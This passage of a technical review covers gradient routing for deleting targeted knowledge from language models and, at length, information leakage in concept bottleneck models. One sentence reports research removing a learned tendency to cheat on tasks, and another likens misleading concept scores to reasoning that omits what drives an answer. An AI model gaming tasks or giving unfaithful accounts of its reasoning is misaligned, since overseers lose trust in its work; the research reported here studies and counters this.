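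The benefit of absorption also appeared in a model with 400 million weights when half of the training text had no label. After deletion, the modular model scored 0.60 on the target subjects, compared with 0.85 for a filtered model that had treated all unlabelled text as general. The modular model's general score was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the better removal to absorption but didn't test that explanation directly. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would probably keep missing the same kinds of text. If it misses every passing mention of a person in a footnote, for instance, the labelled text may not prepare the reserved weights to absorb those mentions.

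With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject. Because the frozen weights never train on text labeled as target, they can only learn the target subjects from text that the labels missed. With half the labels missing, this method scored 0.85 on the target subjects, the same as filtering.

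The relearning test in these experiments was fairly gentle, using about half a million tokens for each subject, compared with the 92 million that the Wikipedia model needed. Roland and colleagues also did only one training run at each of the two largest model sizes. They did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and this is still unknown.

Other researchers have applied masked gradients to existing models. *LACUNA* (2026) uses them on models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, planting personal details in known weights to test whether unlearning methods change the right ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to models with up to 32 billion weights, but to remove a tendency to cheat on tasks rather than stored knowledge.

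*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to move hazardous knowledge that a model has already learned into new weights that can be deleted. The method applies to models that send each token to a few of many experts, and it adds target experts that only hazardous text can change. General text trains the original experts while the target experts are switched off. The researchers expect the hazardous knowledge in the original experts to decay because nothing reinforces it. However, the attention layers and other shared weights stay frozen, so deleting the target experts will not remove any hazardous knowledge in those weights.

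## Concept layers that carry more than their labels

Gradient routing controls which weights can learn a subject. A *concept bottleneck model* controls what information can pass through the middle of a network. The model, usually an image classifier, first turns an image into scores for a list of named concepts and then predicts a label from those scores alone. In one example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the concepts are signs such as bone spurs and the label is the severity of a patient's arthritis. In symbols,

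ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

where x is the image, g is the network that computes the concept scores ĉ, and f is the label predictor that turns them into a predicted label ŷ.

The scores let a person check and correct the model. A radiologist who sees bone spurs that the model missed can set the bone-spur score to 1, and f then computes a new label. This correction is safe only if the score holds nothing except the model's judgement about bone spurs. The layer of scores is an assigned place, and anything in it beyond such judgements is excess content. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that some software uses the same design, with a language model answering fixed questions about a case and a rule turning the answers into a decision.

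Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values that annotators supplied. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

loss = λ · concept loss + label loss

where λ sets how much accurate concepts count.

### Two birds with wings

Suppose a model has to tell gulls from sparrows, and its only concept is "has wings". Both species have wings, so the true value is 1 for every bird, and a label predictor that knew only this would have to guess. But suppose training gives gulls a score of 0.97 and sparrows 0.91. Both scores clearly count as "has wings", so the concept is 100% accurate. The label predictor can still compute

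score for "gull" = 100 · (ĉ − 0.94)

This gives 3 for a gull and −3 for a sparrow, and a sigmoid function turns either value into a 95% probability for the right species.

Joint training favours this arrangement. Compared with giving every bird 0.97, it raises the average concept loss by only about 0.03, while the label loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. This lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 20. Even then, a smaller gap between the scores would add less to the concept loss, and a steeper label predictor could still distinguish them. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found much the same in real training. Excess content fell as they raised λ but levelled off above zero, and when λ was above about 10, models often failed to learn the label properly.

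The usual definition relies on *mutual information*. I(A;B) is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, on average. It is 0 if the two are unrelated, and 1 bit if A settles a question about B that was as open as a coin toss. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ its score and Y the label, the score carries excess content about the label when

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

If gulls and sparrows are equally common, "has wings" gives 0 bits about the species, while its score gives 1 bit. The comparison with C is necessary because a concept should be informative. For example, "has webbed feet" helps identify a gull, so a score that helps only that much has no excess content.

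A score can also carry too much information about another concept. For concepts i and j, this happens when

I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

Birds with black wings often have black tails, so a model's scores for these two concepts should be related. If the scores are more closely related than the true values are, at least one of them contains extra information about the other concept. Parisini and colleagues note that this can help a model, because one score can make up for a bad one.

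### Accurate labels from uninformative concepts

Two papers from 2021 first raised doubts about whether the scores mean what their names suggest. One of them, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a score, on models that identify bird species. For "leg colour" in a jointly trained model, none of the maps highlighted the leg. For "wing pattern", they highlighted the whole bird, even in a model with independent training.

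Saliency maps are a rough tool, but the result has a plausible explanation. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains that each species in the usual version of this bird dataset has a single set of concept labels. A network can therefore recognise the species first and infer the leg colour from it, which reverses the order that the design is meant to impose.

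An experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives stronger evidence. A model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and its only two concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4". The researchers removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always 0. Four of the remaining digits are odd and four are even, so guessing would be right about half the time. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues report in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) that the model was right about 69% of the time. When they repeated the test with a different label predictor, accuracy was 67.3% with graded concept scores and 50.5% with scores rounded to 0 or 1.

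This model had sequential training, so nothing had pushed its concept scores to help with the label. Lockhart and colleagues explain the result with points on a plane. In a simplified version of their example, a concept detector sees only a point's height, and applies a sigmoid to it:

| Height | True concept | Label | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
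| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

The true concept gives no information about the label, because each concept value occurs equally often with each label. But the score preserves the order of the heights, and a label predictor can use that order to infer the label. In the full example, accuracy was 85.6% with graded scores and 49.5% with rounded ones. A graded score therefore contains some excess information even without training on the label, because it is a compressed description of the image, and training on the label can add more.

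### Measuring excess content

Concept accuracy doesn't reveal whether concept scores carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on an artificial dataset. The first had 99.3% concept accuracy and 99.0% label accuracy, and the second had 99.5% and 99.1%. They then replaced every concept score with its true value. The first model's label predictor did as well as one trained on true concepts, while the second model's did 30 percentage points worse. The second predictor had learned to rely on information in the scores that the true values didn't contain.

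Their main measure turns the definition into a number between 0 and 1 for each concept:

concept-task leakage = max(0, [I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y)] / H(Y))

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees a score. It is 1 in the example of the two birds. A similar score covers pairs of concepts. Over eight datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and the accuracy lost after full correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

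Because this measure subtracts one total from another, a bad detector can hide excess content. Suppose a true concept supplies 0.6 bits about the label. Its score retains only 0.3 of those bits but adds 0.2 from elsewhere in the image. The total of 0.5 is below 0.6, so the measure is zero. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by asking what the scores add for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

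I(Y;Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

This would be 0.2 bits in the example. The estimate comes from comparing two classifiers, one trained to predict the label from the true concepts and the other from the true concepts and the scores together. On artificial data, the estimate generally fell when the scores were given less extra information. It was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, so small values need caution.

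Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a test closer to the digit test. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. They then check, starting with the least relevant concepts, whether the model's scores predict the label better than the true values do. In models that learned their concepts from an image-and-language model instead of human annotators, they found that accurate concepts often scored poorly on this and other measures of quality.

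### A low score for a model that bypasses its concepts

A model can score well on all these measures because its label doesn't depend on the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark of cartoon robots that belong to one of two types, with a known rule linking body parts to type. They trained four designs on the same concepts and calculated Parisini and colleagues' two measures, using one training run of each:

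| Design | Concept-task leakage | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ECBM appears to have by far the cleanest concept scores, and the measure correctly shows that they contain little excess information. But until someone corrects a concept, ECBM predicts the label from the image, so the scores don't have to carry anything extra. A user who took them as the reasons for the label would be misled, as with written reasoning that omits what determines the answer.

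Correcting ECBM's concepts reveals the bypass, because the model then switches to predicting from those concepts. In a version with automatic concept labels, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 66.2% when the researchers corrected at most one concept per robot, even though the corrections matched the dataset.

Skirzyński and colleagues also devised a good test of whether a model *uses* excess content. They replaced each model's graded concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers, turning 0.8, for example, into a plain "yes". This doesn't change which concepts the model judged present, so a model that used only the concepts should give the same label. With concepts written by a language model and labelled automatically, the bottleneck model lost 7.8 percentage points of accuracy on the affected robots. It lost the same amount when given the dataset's concept values. A standard model trained on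 the concepts in the true rule lost nothing with its own answers and gained 25.4 points with the true ones.

Some of the loss in the automatically labelled model may instead come from extreme scores. A "yes" or "no" moves a concept's score close to the top or bottom of its usual range, and a combination of many such scores may be unlike any the label predictor was trained on. But on real photographs of 25 bird species, correcting every concept also reduced a similar model's accuracy, from 84.8% to 44.5%, though this was a single training run.

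### Removing the excess

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the training objective is at fault. The concept loss requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but it doesn't prevent the score from containing more, and in principle the score could encode the whole image. They tested this by leaving some properties of the images off the concept list and trying to recover them from the scores. Some of these properties were useless for predicting the label, but in one dataset the scores still removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about them. Ordinary training doesn't make a model discard information that it doesn't need to predict the label.

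Their remedy adds a penalty equal to the squared distance between a concept's score and its target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A gull and a sparrow both have wings, so the penalty pushes both their wing scores towards 3. The method also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small differences hard to use. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with one trained using the strongest penalty they tried. "Unlisted information" is the fraction by which knowing the scores reduces uncertainty about relevant unlisted properties.

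| Dataset | Unlisted information, ordinary | With penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On the artificial images, the penalty removed all the unlisted information that the researchers measured, along with most of the label accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues say this drop shouldn't count against the method, because the listed concepts never supported the higher accuracy. That is fair for these datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the penalty lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any of the unlisted information.

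The measure can also miss information about the label, which matters most. On Shapes3D, the test looked for the colours of the floor and walls, while the label was the shape of an object. A weak penalty reduced the measured unlisted information to 2.5% but left label accuracy at 100%. Designs that pass on only yes-or-no concepts reached about 30% on the same task, so the weakly penalised scores must still have contained a lot about the label.

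Rounding every score to 0 or 1 is simpler, but it discards the model's uncertainty, which can be legitimate evidence. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' examples, the concept can't be judged for any point with one of the two labels, so uncertainty about the concept is a sign of that label. Accuracy was 99.7% with graded scores and 51.9% with rounded ones. They raised it to 95.2% by running the detector many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each result and averaging the rounded results. The same method correctly stayed at chance in the example with the four heights, but it reached only 59.5% in a third example, where uncertainty was a subtler clue.

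Even a rounded score can carry extra information. If a detector wrongly outputs "no wings" for every penguin and is right about all other birds, its errors identify the penguins. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* therefore warns that leakage may persist whatever form the scores take. Parisini and colleagues, by contrast, treat rounded models as free of leakage by construction, and measured leakage close to zero. But their label predictors were trained independently, on true concepts, so they could not learn what the detector's errors meant, even though those errors could still be informative to someone else.

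### The case for keeping some of it

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept models need some excess content because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its concept list omits "scales". In the notation above, the image contains information about the label that the concepts lack, so I(Y;X | C) is greater than zero. A model restricted to the concepts cannot use that information.

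The main experiment uses a bird dataset with only 22 of its 112 concepts. An independently trained model, which should have very little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, which adds 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 concept scores, identified 73.3%. The unnamed numbers are closer to a way around the concept scores than to extra information inside them, but Espinosa Zarlenga counts both as leakage.

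Extra information is *benign*, on this account, if it meets two conditions. It must supply what the listed concepts lack, and the information about each listed concept must stay in the part of the layer that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss:

extra term = label loss when every listed concept has its true value

The 500 numbers keep their own values during this step, so they are most useful if they hold information that the 22 concepts don't. Corrections barely affected several leaky designs without the extra term, but made them more accurate with it.

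Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the hybrid and the independent model use their concepts. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in both. The overlap was 4.45 between two training runs of the independent model, but only 2.01 between the independent model and a hybrid trained without the extra term. This is good evidence that the concepts have similar roles in the two models, but it doesn't show how much they contribute to a prediction, since hundreds of small weights can outweigh five large ones. The unnamed numbers must contribute a lot, because they are the difference between the hybrid and the independent model.

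The robots provide a separate test of the same idea. The concept list named six types of foot, but the test included four more that the models had never seen. CEM, which passes a vector for each concept instead of a single score, was 85.8% accurate before corrections, compared with 77.6% for the standard design. After full correction, CEM reached 87.6% and the standard design 85.7%. The extra information helped, but CEM still didn't beat an ordinary network without concepts, which reached 88%. A probe trained on CEM's vectors for the new foot types recovered the foot shape with 99% accuracy, while probes trained on the familiar types reached only 30–90% on the new ones. The vectors contained the missing concept in a form that the label predictor hadn't learned to use.

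The two sides agree that concept lists are usually incomplete but disagree about what to give up. Almudévar and colleagues accept less accurate predictions so that each score measures only the concept it is named for. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that people won't use a much less accurate model, and adds that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That last claim seems wrong. A model that predicts only from 22 clean scores may often misidentify the bird, but anyone can trace its mistakes to those scores. With the hybrid, a user can't tell whether a prediction came from the concepts or from the 500 unnamed numbers.

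How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. For sorting bird photographs, the more accurate model is probably better. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and the model may encode signs of spread in the score for the tumour's appearance. A doctor who corrects that score could unknowingly erase this evidence.

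Sometimes it is better to add concepts to the list. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* explores whether experts could use graded scores to find missing concepts. Someone who asked why gulls score higher than sparrows on "has wings" might discover that the network responds to wing length, and could add "long wings" as a separate concept. This works only for differences that people can recognise and name, and Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that anyone can list all the important ones in advance.
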